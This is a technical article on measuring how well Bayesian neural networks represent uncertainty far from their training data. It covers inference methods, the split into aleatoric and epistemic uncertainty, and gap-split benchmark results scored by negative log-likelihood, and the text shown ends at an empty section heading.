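# How well Bayesian neural networks represent uncertainty far from their training data, and how to measure it

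## How a Bayesian neural network arrives at its uncertainty

A neural network returns an output for any correctly formatted input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Anyone who acts on that output has to know whether the network's confidence is still reliable. The Bayesian neural network (BNN) is one of the main proposals for keeping that confidence reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

An ordinary network is a function $f_w(x)$ of an input $x$ with adjustable weights $w$. Training searches for one setting of the weights whose outputs are close to the observed ones, and every later prediction uses that setting. A BNN instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which amounts to a population of networks. Many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well. These networks have to agree near the data because they all fit it, but they can disagree elsewhere.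 *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* describes the intuition that the networks will disagree on inputs very unlike the training data, which will appear as high predictive uncertainty. This is not guaranteed, and with some of the practical methods below, the uncertainty can fail to grow away from the data.

### From prior to prediction

Regression with one input is enough to show all the machinery. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a case of this kind: they take a sine wave, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, and observe the result in two separate clusters of inputs. Their network has one hidden layer of 50 units, which comes to 151 weights if one counts the constant terms (biases) as weights. The model of an observation is

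$$y = f_w(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

so each setting of the weights gives a curve, and the observed points scatter around the curve with variance $\sigma^2$.

The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing any data. The typical choice, given in *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026), is an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight, $p(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i; 0, \sigma_i^2)$. Few people have beliefs about individual weights, so modellers choose this prior largely for convenience. But every setting of the weights defines a function, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions, and far from the data the prior largely determines the uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a Gaussian prior on the weights of a deep network gives little guarantee of meaningful uncertainty there.

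The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability density that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed outputs in the data set $\mathcal{D}$. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood falls quickly as the errors grow. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$, a network that misses a single observation by 0.2 has a likelihood about 55 ($e^4$) times that of a network that misses it by 0.6.

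Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

Taking logarithms in the regression case makes the connection with ordinary training visible:

$$\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_n \big(y_n - f_w(x_n)\big)^2 - \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \text{constant}.$$

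The sum over $n$ is the usual squared error, and the sum over $i$ is a penalty on large weights, called weight decay. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) notes that picking the most probable $w$ under a Gaussian prior is the same as training with that penalty. Ordinary training therefore looks for a peak of the posterior, while a BNN is supposed to use the whole posterior.

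The formula also shows why distance from the data matters. The likelihood depends on the weights only through the outputs $f_w(x_n)$ at the training inputs. If two networks have the same outputs there but differ far from the data, their likelihoods are equal, so their relative probability is the same in the posterior as in the prior.

To predict the output at a new input $x$, one averages over the posterior:

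$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

The integral is the predictive distribution. Computed without approximation, it is the exact predictive, which depends only on the chosen prior, network and data. In practice, people compute the right-hand side by drawing $M$ settings of the weights, running the network once with each, and averaging the $M$ resulting distributions. If the draws come from an approximation to the posterior, the result is an approximate predictive. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses 100 draws from such an approximation in its benchmark.

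Averaging over sampled networks can introduce two separate errors. The first comes from using too few draws, which makes the average imprecise, and more draws reduce it. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), who study BNNs on small embedded processors, show that the measure of disagreement between networks needs more draws to settle than the measure of noise does, especially on inputs from outside the training domain. The second error comes from drawing from the wrong distribution, in which case more draws only estimate the wrong answer more precisely.

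*Bayesian Neural Networks* criticizes the common practice of calling a network a BNN merely because it outputs a distribution. A network can output both a mean and a variance for $y$ and still have a single fixed setting of its weights. Such a network can learn how noisy the data are at each input, but it has no other weight settings whose predictions could differ from its own.

### Noise and disagreement

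A wide predictive distribution can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outputs that more data would not remove, such as measurement error in a sensor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and appears as disagreement among the networks that fit the data. In regression, the predictive variance splits exactly into a term for each.

Fix an input $x$. Under one network the output $y$ has mean $f_w(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so the mean of $y^2$ is $f_w(x)^2 + \sigma^2$. Average this over the posterior, and the mean of $y^2$ under the predictive distribution is $\mathbb{E}_w[f_w(x)^2] + \sigma^2$. The predictive mean is $\mathbb{E}_w[f_w(x)]$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which leaves

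$$\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[f_w(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}_w[f_w(x)]^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic term is the variance of the networks' outputs at $x$. The identity is known as the law of total variance, and Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) use it in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to split the uncertainty of BNNs into epistemic and noise terms. If the noise varies with the input or the network, its variance, averaged over the posterior, replaces $\sigma^2$. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) points out that if the noise is constant, as in the running case, any change in the width of the predictive distribution from one input to another must come from the epistemic term.

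Suppose four networks drawn from the posterior, and a noise variance of 0.04.

| Input | Outputs of the four networks | Mean | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the data | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| Far from the data | −2, 0, 1, 5 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 6.54 |

At the far input, the outputs differ from their mean by −3, −1, 0 and 4. The squares of these differences add up to 26, and dividing by four gives a variance of 6.5. This follows the sample formula in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023); dividing by three to correct for the small sample would give 8.67. The mean prediction is 1.0 at both inputs, so a user who sees only the mean cannot tell them apart. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 0.6 to 1.4 near the data and about −4.1 to 6.1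 far away.

The variance doesn't describe the shape of the predictive distribution. At the far input, the average of the four distributions has four narrow bumps at −2, 0, 1 and 5, each with standard deviation 0.2, so an output near 3 has practically no probability. In a single Gaussian with the same mean of 1 and variance of 6.54, 3 would be within one standard deviation of the mean. With hundreds of networks the bumps would usually merge, but the predictive distribution still need not be Gaussian.

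The epistemic term measures how much the networks' predictions differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth. If all four networks had predicted 5.0 at the far input, the term would be zero, whatever the correct answer was. The term can also be large when the predictions vary widely around a correct mean.

For classifiers, variance is awkward, because the output is a list of class probabilities. The usual replacement is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which is zero when one class has all the probability:

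$$\underbrace{\mathrm{H}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_w\, p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\, \mathrm{H}\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{I}(y, w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The term $\mathrm{I}(y, w)$ is the mutual information between output and weights, which measures how much one would learn about the output by learning the right weights. The lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* give two three-class predictions that are almost identical after averaging, both with a top probability of about 0.34 and a total entropy of 1.10. The epistemic part is 0.016 in the first, where every sampled network spreads its probability evenly, and 1.084 in the second, where each network puts nearly all its probability on one class but the class differs between networks.

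Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy version on regression problems whose answers they knew. In one, they generated 750 points from $y = 7\sin(x) + 3|\cos(x/2)|\,\varepsilon$, with inputs clustered around −4, 0 and 4, so that both the noise and the amount of data varied with $x$. Epistemic uncertainty was high where there were few points. Total uncertainty did not identify those places because the noise dominated it. In a simulated system with two state variables, data were scarcest in one corner of the state space, but epistemic uncertainty peaked in another, where the system's behavior was more complicated and harder to learn. Epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on more than the number of nearby data points, even when it works as intended.

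### Methods for computing the average

The integral is hard to compute because it has so many dimensions. It has 151 for the small regression network and more than 11 million for ResNet-18, an image classifier that Daxberger and Nalisnick use. The methods below differ in what they use in place of the exact posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares the procedure to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the current setting of the weights, and the height is minus the log of the posterior density. Each round gives the puck a random momentum, simulates its slide in small steps using the gradient, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulation. HMC needs the prior, the likelihood and their gradients, but not $p(\mathcal{D})$,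 which only raises or lowers the whole surface. It returns a list of weight settings. HMC assumes no particular shape for the posterior, but its samples converge to the posterior only as the number of rounds grows. Running enough rounds takes an extreme amount of computation for all but small networks, so researchers mostly use HMC as a standard of comparison.

Mean-field variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation, and adjust these numbers by gradient descent until the resulting distribution $q(w)$ is as close as possible to the posterior. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising

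$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

which rewards fitting the data and penalises moving away from the prior. The output is two numbers per weight, from which one can draw as many networks as one likes. The method assumes that the weights are independent of each other in the posterior. That is a strong assumption. If a function depends on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, and independent Gaussians cannot express such a trade-off.

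The Laplace approximation starts from one network that somebody has already trained. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves at that setting of the weights and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature, wide in directions where the fit hardly changes and narrow where it changes fast. The linearised version, which Foong and colleagues use, also treats the network's output as linear in the weights around the trained setting $\hat{w}$. The predictive distribution is then a Gaussian with mean $f_{\hat{w}}(x)$ and variance

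$$\sigma^2 + g(x)^{\mathsf{T}}\, \Sigma\, g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the fitted Gaussian. The two terms are again noise and disagreement. Laplace needs no retraining, but it assumes that a single Gaussian bump describes the posterior, and the full matrix of curvatures for 11 million weights would have about 120 trillion entries. In practice people simplify the matrix or apply the method to a subset of the weights.

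Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time, a method called Monte Carlo dropout that works on any network with dropout. The user runs the same input through the network several dozen times, with different units off each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. One can read this as variational inference in which every weight is either at its learned value (up to scaling) or at zero. Under this reading, one assumes that the distribution of these on-off patterns, at a dropout rate the user typically sets by hand, is a reasonable approximation of the posterior.

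A deep ensemble is a few networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The average of their predictions serves as the predictive distribution. This procedure does not sample from a posterior, and Klein and colleagues note that both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout lack the formal foundations of HMC and variational inference. The working assumption is that different starting weights lead to solutions about as varied as samples from the posterior. Ensembles are still simple and widely used, and their main practical drawback is that every member must be trained and stored.

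For one kind of model none of this is necessary. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions such that the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The user chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and in regression with Gaussian noise the exact predictive follows by linear algebra. Its variance at $x$ is

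$$\sigma^2 + k(x, x) - k_x^{\mathsf{T}} (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between training inputs and $k_x$ those between $x$ and the training inputs. Take a single observation, noise variance 0.04 and the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$. The epistemic part is then 0.04 at the observed input, 0.65 at a distance of 1, and all but indistinguishable from its prior value of 1 at a distance of 3.

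As a BNN's hidden layers grow wider, with the prior variances scaled to match, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) uses exact inference in this limit to check approximate methods on networks 50 units wide. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) uses a Gaussian process and a BNN with HMC as its gold standards on points from a cubic curve with a gap in the inputs.

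### What "far from the data" can mean

With one input, an unfamiliar point can lie in a gap between training points. The data then constrain the function at both ends of the gap but leave it open in the middle. Foong and colleagues create similar gaps in real data sets with several inputs. They sort the points by one input, hold out the middle third for testing, train on the rest, and repeat this for every input.

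In extrapolation, the point lies beyond the outermost data, so the data constrain the function on only one side. This is obvious in one dimension but easy to miss with many inputs. If height and weight rise together in the training data, a very tall and very light person falls within the range of each input but outside the cloud of data. Ordinary classifiers are also known to become overconfident when they extrapolate. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Hein and others for networks built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. As a training input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in its answer becomes arbitrarily high. This happens because the network is made of linear pieces. Far enough out, the class scores grow along straight lines, so the gap between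 the top score and the rest keeps widening, and the final step turns that gap into a probability close to one.

Sometimes the inputs are of a familiar kind but their quality or frequency has changed. Daxberger and Nalisnick use two standard tests of changed quality: handwritten digits rotated by increasing angles, and small photographs with more than a dozen types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. These inputs still have a correct label, although at some point it becomes hard for anyone to make out. A change in frequency leaves each single prediction as it was, because the predictive distribution at a given $x$ depends on $x$ and the training data and not on how often $x$ turns up later. But it does change the average over all inputs. In the four-network example, the average predictive variance is 0.11 if 1% of inputs resemble the far one, and 3.29 if half of them do.

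Finally, an input may belong to none of the model's classes. Klein and colleagues show pictures of clothing to a classifier trained only on the ten digits, so none of its labels can be correct. They also mention a driverless car that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco in 2023, which they attribute to the system having no concept of wet concrete. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that label every pixel of an image and may confidently mislabel objects of a kind absent from their training data. Regression with one input has no equivalent problem, because every $x$ has some distribution of $y$, even if nobody has observed it.

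## What to compare with when the true distribution is unknown

Nobody has measured the true outputs far from a BNN's training data, so we have to compare its predictions there with something else. Several comparisons are possible, and they expose different faults, so it helps to distinguish the faults first.

### Three distributions

There are three distributions to distinguish: the true distribution, $p^*(y \mid x)$, which repeated measurements at an input $x$ would follow; the exact predictive, $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$; and the approximate predictive, $q(y \mid x)$, which a practical method computes in place of the exact one.

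If the exact predictive differs from the true distribution, the cause is the data, the model or the prior, not inference. There may be too little data near $x$ to determine what the function does there. The network or the noise model may be unable to produce the true distribution, for example because it assumes constant noise where the noise varies. Or the prior may give too little probability to functions like the true one. A difference between the exact and the approximate predictive comes from inference. The method may have assumed the wrong shape for the posterior, its optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution, or it may have averaged too few draws. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, makes the same distinction between approximating the model and approximating the computation. He also warns that the two interact, so the same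 simplification of the posterior can be severe for one network and mild for another.

For example, three units away from its single observation, the Gaussian process with noise variance 0.04 has a predictive distribution with a mean of about 0 and a variance of 1.04. Suppose the true function equals 1.5 there and an approximate method reports a standard deviation of only 0.3.

| Distribution at the far input | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
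|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Exact predictive | 0 | 1.02 | −2.0 to 2.0 |
| Approximate predictive | 0 | 0.30 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

The exact predictive is correctly five times as wide as the true distribution, because it includes uncertainty about the function. The approximate predictive has nearly the same width as the true distribution, but its interval misses almost every output. Far from the data, a good predictive distribution has to be wide enough to allow for the different functions consistent with the data, so the aim there can't be to reproduce the true distribution.

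More data at $x$ would close the difference if a lack of data caused it. Farquhar cites two theorems on what happens as data accumulate. The posterior concentrates on the true process if the network can represent it, and otherwise on the representable process closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. He infers that an expressive network is unlikely to end up far wrong. But this divergence is averaged over the kinds of input that the data came from, so the inference doesn't extend to other inputs.

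Errors in the prior and in the inference can also cancel. Suppose real functions vary with a standard deviation of 1 far from the data, the modeller chose a prior with a standard deviation of 3, and the inference method shrinks the spread to a third. The approximate predictive then has about the right width, although both steps were wrong. Comparing it only with real outputs would hide the inference error, but if the exact predictive were the only reference, the method would be penalised for an answer that happens to be better.

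### What calibration means where there are no data

Coverage is the share of observed outputs that fall inside the predicted intervals. A method is calibrated if its coverage matches the stated level at every level, so its 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outputs. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026), which predicts the temperature at which materials lose their permanent magnetism, measures calibration as the average absolute difference between stated and observed coverage across levels. If a method's 80% intervals contain 70% of the outputs and its 90% intervals contain 84%, the average difference is 8 percentage points.

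Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A method that ignored the input and always reported the overall spread of the training outputs would be calibrated on similar test data, but useless for telling one input from another. So people report calibration together with sharpness, a summary of how wide the intervals are.

Counting outputs inside intervals requires outputs, and far from the data there are none. Calibration can still have a meaning there if one averages over functions instead of test points. Let $C(x, \mathcal{D})$ be an interval that contains 95% of the exact predictive at $x$. Imagine that nature first draws a function from the prior, then produces the training data from it with the assumed noise, and finally produces a new output at $x$ in the same way. Given the data, the new output follows $p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$ by definition, so

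$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x, \mathcal{D}) \mid \mathcal{D}\big) = 0.95 \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{D}.$$

Averaging over all possible data sets still gives 0.95. The argument does not depend on how far $x$ is from the data, so the result holds at every input.

The 95% coverage does not hold for one fixed function. In the example above, the exact interval at the far input runs from −2 to 2. If the function equals 0.5 there, practically every output falls inside the interval, and if it equals 3, practically none does. About one in 22 functions drawn from this prior lies outside the interval at that input. The 95% is therefore mostly an average over many functions with coverage near 100% and a few with coverage near zero. A user has only one real function, and if its coverage is near zero, a good average over other functions does not help.

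This also limits the evidence from a test in one far region. Real functions are usually smooth, so if a prediction is too low at one point, it is probably too low at neighbouring points too. Two hundred test outputs from a single gap are therefore more like a handful of independent tests than two hundred, and coverage in that gap can be 0% or 100% even with the right prior and exact inference.

The functions $x^3$ and $x^3 + 20\,e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$, from Lorsung's *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), show how the right uncertainty depends on the prior. The training inputs lie between −4 and −2 and between 2 and 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. At these inputs the functions differ by at most $20e^{-4} \approx 0.37$, about an eighth of the noise, so the training data can hardly distinguish them. Near zero the difference reaches almost 20, so a narrow band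 around the cubic is right for the first function but badly wrong for the second. Lorsung adds that if one knows from physics that the answer is a multiple of $x^3$, the narrow band is better and a wide one overstates the uncertainty. He concludes that good uncertainty has no ground truth independent of the task and of what one knew beforehand.

### Why an ordinary test set is a weak guide

The usual benchmark for BNN regression is a group of real data sets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), on subjects such as concrete strength and wine quality. Researchers split each data set at random into training and test points, so the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and few of them are far from the training data.

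Suppose that two methods both have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.5 on inputs near the data. NLL is a score for which lower is better. On far inputs, one method scores 20 and the other 3. If 0.1% of the test inputs are far away, the averages are

$$0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 20 \approx 0.52 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.999 \times 0.5 + 0.001 \times 3 \approx 0.50.$$

Ordinary variation between test sets would easily hide that difference, and a random test set of 1,000 points has a 37% chance of containing no inputs far from the training data. If 20% of the inputs after deployment are far from the training data, the averages become 4.4 and 1.0.

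Coverage has the same weakness. If a method's 95% intervals contain 95% of the outputs near the data but none of the outputs for the 0.1% of inputs that are far away, its overall coverage is still 94.9%. Coverage can even be exactly 95% when the intervals far from the data contain no outputs. This happens if 5% of the inputs are far away and the intervals near the data are wide enough to contain every output.

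Choosing a weight penalty by its score on a test set of this kind can also favor an overconfident model. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* compares two versions of a neural linear model, a network in which only the last layer is Bayesian, so that layer's posterior can be computed exactly. The version with no penalty on large weights became uncertain in a gap between the training points. The version with a strong penalty was almost as confident in the gap as on the data, yet it scored very slightly better on the test set.

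Papers on new methods still use random splits. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) repeats every test 50 times with different random splits and starting weights, and its tests include four UCI data sets with 506 to 1,599 points each. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses 20 random splits for most data sets and reports the coverage and width of 95% intervals. Repetition makes the averages more precise, but it does not move the test inputs further from the training data.

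Farquhar argues on more general grounds that one cannot rank approximations to a posterior without specifying a utility function, which assigns values to good and bad predictions, and a distribution of inputs on which to predict. His formulation assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Evaluating predictions far from that data requires dropping this assumption, choosing the test inputs deliberately, and finding something to compare the predictions with.

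### Stand-ins for the truth

The simplest choice is synthetic data from a known formula, which gives the true distribution at every input, however far from the training points. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses the curve $\sin(x) + 0.05x$, with noise that varies along $x$ and gaps in the training data. It compares the predicted mean with the curve and the predicted noise with the added noise. The paper has no true value for epistemic uncertainty, so it measures how that uncertainty correlates with the sparsity of the training data, and illustrates how this measure can mislead.

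Such a correlation does not depend on scale, so a method could report a hundredth of the right uncertainty everywhere and keep the same score. It also assumes that epistemic uncertainty depends only on how sparse the data are, which was not true in the simulated system of Depeweg and colleagues. It is better to check whether the predicted bands contain the known curve, both near the data and far away. But with only one curve, a method whose prior happens to favour such curves will look better than it deserves, so the check should be repeated on many randomly drawn functions.

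*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) draws its synthetic functions from a Gaussian process on the interval from 0 to 10. The training inputs form three clusters of 50 points, each within 0.1 of a randomly placed centre, and 250 test inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval. The clusters cover at most 6% of the interval, so almost all the test inputs lie away from the data. The reference is the exact predictive distribution of the same Gaussian process. Because the functions come from the prior that the reference uses, its intervals have the right coverage on average at every input. A method whose intervals are narrower or wider than the reference's therefore departs from the best possible prediction given those data.

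A Gaussian process gives the exact posterior only for its own prior. A BNN usually implies a different prior over functions, so their predictions can differ even when inference in both is exact. Foong and colleagues reduce this problem by giving their Gaussian process the kernel of the infinitely wide BNN, though a network of 50 units only approximates that limit.

Agreement with a Gaussian process in one dimension is also weak evidence that a method will work in higher dimensions. The running case of regression with one input is still good for finding faults. Lorsung placed training points at distances between 1 and 2 from the origin, leaving a gap in the middle, and measured uncertainty along rays from the origin. With one input, every method except Monte Carlo dropout came close to the Gaussian process. With two and three inputs, the ordinary neural linear model gave hardly any uncertainty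 even where there were no data, and ensembles gave too much. Only a modified neural linear model that Lorsung had helped to develop still matched the Gaussian process.

Testing inference in a BNN requires a reference predictive distribution for the same network, prior and data, which usually comes from HMC. On their sine wave with two clusters, Foong and colleagues discarded the first 10,000 rounds of HMC and collected samples from the next 20,000. HMC gave smaller error bars in the clusters than between them, while mean-field inference with the same network gave error bars of similar size in both places. This difference is due to the inference, since a problem with the network or the prior would have affected HMC too. The comparison cannot show that HMC's uncertainty is correct, because a bad prior gives a bad reference, which a method can still reproduce perfectly.

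HMC samples also only approximate the exact posterior. Farquhar notes that there is no sure way to tell when the sampler has run long enough, and that it can take a very long time to cross from one peak of the posterior to another. He still considers HMC the best available way to inspect the posterior closely. Comparing an approximation with the HMC reference also requires a measure of distance, such as the Wasserstein distance between predictive distributions. Farquhar lists several such measures, which can rank approximations differently, and sees no reason in advance to call one of them correct.

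Real outputs from a held-out region come from the true distribution, so using them requires no assumed generator or prior. There is usually only one output per input, which shows whether a prediction made that output probable but not what the whole true distribution looks like. The comparison also can't separate a bad prior from bad inference, because it tests only the final prediction. And the region can't be entirely unexplored, since someone had to collect outputs there.

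### The gap splits and their results

Foong and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark by creating gaps in real data sets. Here is the full procedure for energy, a data set on the heating needs of buildings that has 768 points and eight inputs.

1. Choose one input and sort the 768 points by its value.
2. Remove the middle third, 256 points, and keep it for testing.
3. Set aside 10% of the other 512 points to choose the training settings, then train again on all 512 with the best settings.
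4. Compute the average score on the 256 removed points.
5. Repeat for each of the other seven inputs, and average the eight results.

They did this for nine UCI data sets and compared the results with those from the standard random splits. A good method should score well on the random splits, which shows that it fits the data, and should avoid very bad scores in the gaps. The table gives the NLL for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and the smooth tanh activation, with standard errors for the gaps. The Naval data set describes the condition of a ship's propulsion plant. Its NLL can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

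| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.12 | 104.5 ± 61.6 | −5.48 | 260.3 ± 47.2 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.82 | 100.2 ± 59.5 | −5.79 | 385.3 ± 82.5 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.82 | 6.5 ± 2.8 | −6.40 | 15.7 ± 4.3 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | 1.76 | 9.2 ± 4.2 | −3.37 | −2.2 ± 0.1 |
| Sampled Laplace | 2.77 | 14.1 ± 7.0 | −3.19 | −2.2 ± 0.1 |

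Scores are in nats, and each additional nat means that the method gave the outputs a density lower by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. On the random splits, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace are equal on energy and about 0.6 nats apart on naval. In the gaps, mean-field inference is worse than linearised Laplace by about 94 nats on energy and 370 on naval, and does no better than ordinary training, which has no epistemic uncertainty. With rectified linear units, the naval scores are even worse, at 886 for ordinary training and 1,962 for mean-field inference. For an ordinary network with constant noise, a score of 886 means that the typical error is about 42 times the network's predicted standard deviation.

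Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace is the only method that does well on the random splits and avoids catastrophic failure in the gaps. That is fair relative to the other methods, but linearised Laplace still loses 22 nats on naval when the test moves into the gap. Full-covariance variational inference, which fits one joint Gaussian to all the weights, does far better there. So does sampled Laplace, which draws weights from the Laplace Gaussian and runs the network without linearising it. But a good score in the gap is worth little without a good score near the data, and both methods score about 3 nats worse on the random split. Their scores hardly depend on where the test points are, as one would expect if their predictions were wide everywhere. In the sine-wave test, the error bars of sampled Laplace would have filled the whole figure.

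On the energy data set, the standard error for ordinary training is 61.6 over eight splits, which implies a standard deviation of about 174 between splits. That is larger than the average, so a few of the eight gaps must produce most of the bad result. Mean-field inference with two layers of rectified linear units scored 23 ± 19 on energy, which is not clearly worse than linearised Laplace. The naval result is much more certain. On the other seven data sets, linearised Laplace and mean-field inference performed about equally well in the gaps.

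The size of the failure also depends heavily on training. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, got the gap splits from Foong and tuned their networks more thoroughly. They ran 50 steps of an automated search over the weight penalty, two learning rates and the length of training, whereas Foong and colleagues had tried a small grid of values. Neither group used outputs from the gap for tuning. For ordinary training with one layer of rectified linear units, the gap score fell from 68 to 4 on energy and from 886 to 12 on naval. Both new scores are slightly better than those of linearised Laplace in the table, although the networks and settings differ. The benchmark therefore shows that ordinary training can fail by hundreds of nats in a gap, but it doesn't give a fixed measure of how much worse ordinary training is.

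The same experiments contain the clearest example of a misleading random split. In one version of the neural linear model, the earlier layers are trained to make the training outputs as probable as possible, averaged over the weights of the last layer, with a penalty on large weights. With two hidden layers, this model scored −8.58 on the random splits of naval, within 0.03 nats of the best result, but in the gaps it scored 12,295, the worst result of all. Its predictions in the gaps were fairly accurate, with a typical error of 0.01 compared with 0.02 for the ordinary one-layer network that scored 12, but it was far too confident in them.

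### What one gap leaves untested

Removing the middle third of the values of one input doesn't always create an unfamiliar region. If the input has little influence on the output, the function is the same in the gap as elsewhere. Even if the input matters, the removed points may resemble the training points in all other respects. On the wine data, Foong and colleagues got the same NLL from ordinary training, 0.98, on the random splits and in the gaps. It is therefore not an error if a method doesn't become more uncertain in such a gap.

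To avoid uninformative tests, Lorsung removed the middle third only for the inputs that correlate most strongly with the output, which left six gaps in three data sets. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* compares epistemic uncertainty inside and outside the same six gaps. For superplasticizer, an ingredient of concrete, the Gaussian process was 119% more uncertain in the gap, and its typical error rose from 5.9 to 8.0. For the number of rooms in the Boston housing data, all nine methods were *less* uncertain in the gap, the Gaussian process by 16%, and its typical error hardly changed, from 3.1 to 3.3. Boston has 13 inputs, and a house with a middling number of rooms probably lies near the centre of the data, while the points outside the gap include the extreme houses. So removing the middle of an input may not give a useful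 test, even if that input correlates strongly with the output.

It helps to look at the error and the uncertainty together. For one input of the yacht data, the typical error of Monte Carlo dropout rose from 0.9 outside the gap to 6.8 inside it, while its epistemic uncertainty fell by about half. The rise in error shows that the gap was unfamiliar to dropout, so its uncertainty should have risen too. When neither the error nor the uncertainty rises, as with the Boston housing data, the test doesn't show how the method behaves in unfamiliar regions.

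The splits remain in use in altered form. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* applies ten gap splits to each of eight UCI data sets and reserves 10% of the points outside each gap for comparison. It takes the inputs in order and starts again from the first when they run out, so on a data set with eight inputs, two are used twice. It measures errors against a network trained on the full data set, including the gap, instead of against the noisy outputs. This removes noise from the comparison, but it measures agreement with another network rather than with the world. The paper then computes the correlation between predicted standard deviation and absolute error over points from inside and outside the gap. This can show whether a method is more uncertain where its errors are larger, but not whether its intervals are wide enough, because a correlation ignores scale.

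All of these tests cover regions between data, and a method can do well there and badly in extrapolation, or the reverse. Ober and Rasmussen saw this on a noisy cubic with no training inputs between −2 and 2. A neural linear model built on an ordinarily trained network did worse than that network alone in the gap, but better at the outer edges. Holding out the highest or lowest third of an input would test the edges directly. This would still miss unusual combinations of individually ordinary inputs, like the very tall and very light person, because sorting by one input at a time never isolates them.

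## What negative log-likelihood rewards and what it misses

The gap splits provide test outputs from regions without training data, and the NLL scores the prediction for each output. Most studies of BNNs report this score, often as evidence that one inference method is better than another. A low NLL shows that a method predicted the test outputs well, but it is much weaker evidence that the method approximated the posterior well, and it can be misleading about the approximation even when the test set is large.

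### The two terms of the Gaussian score

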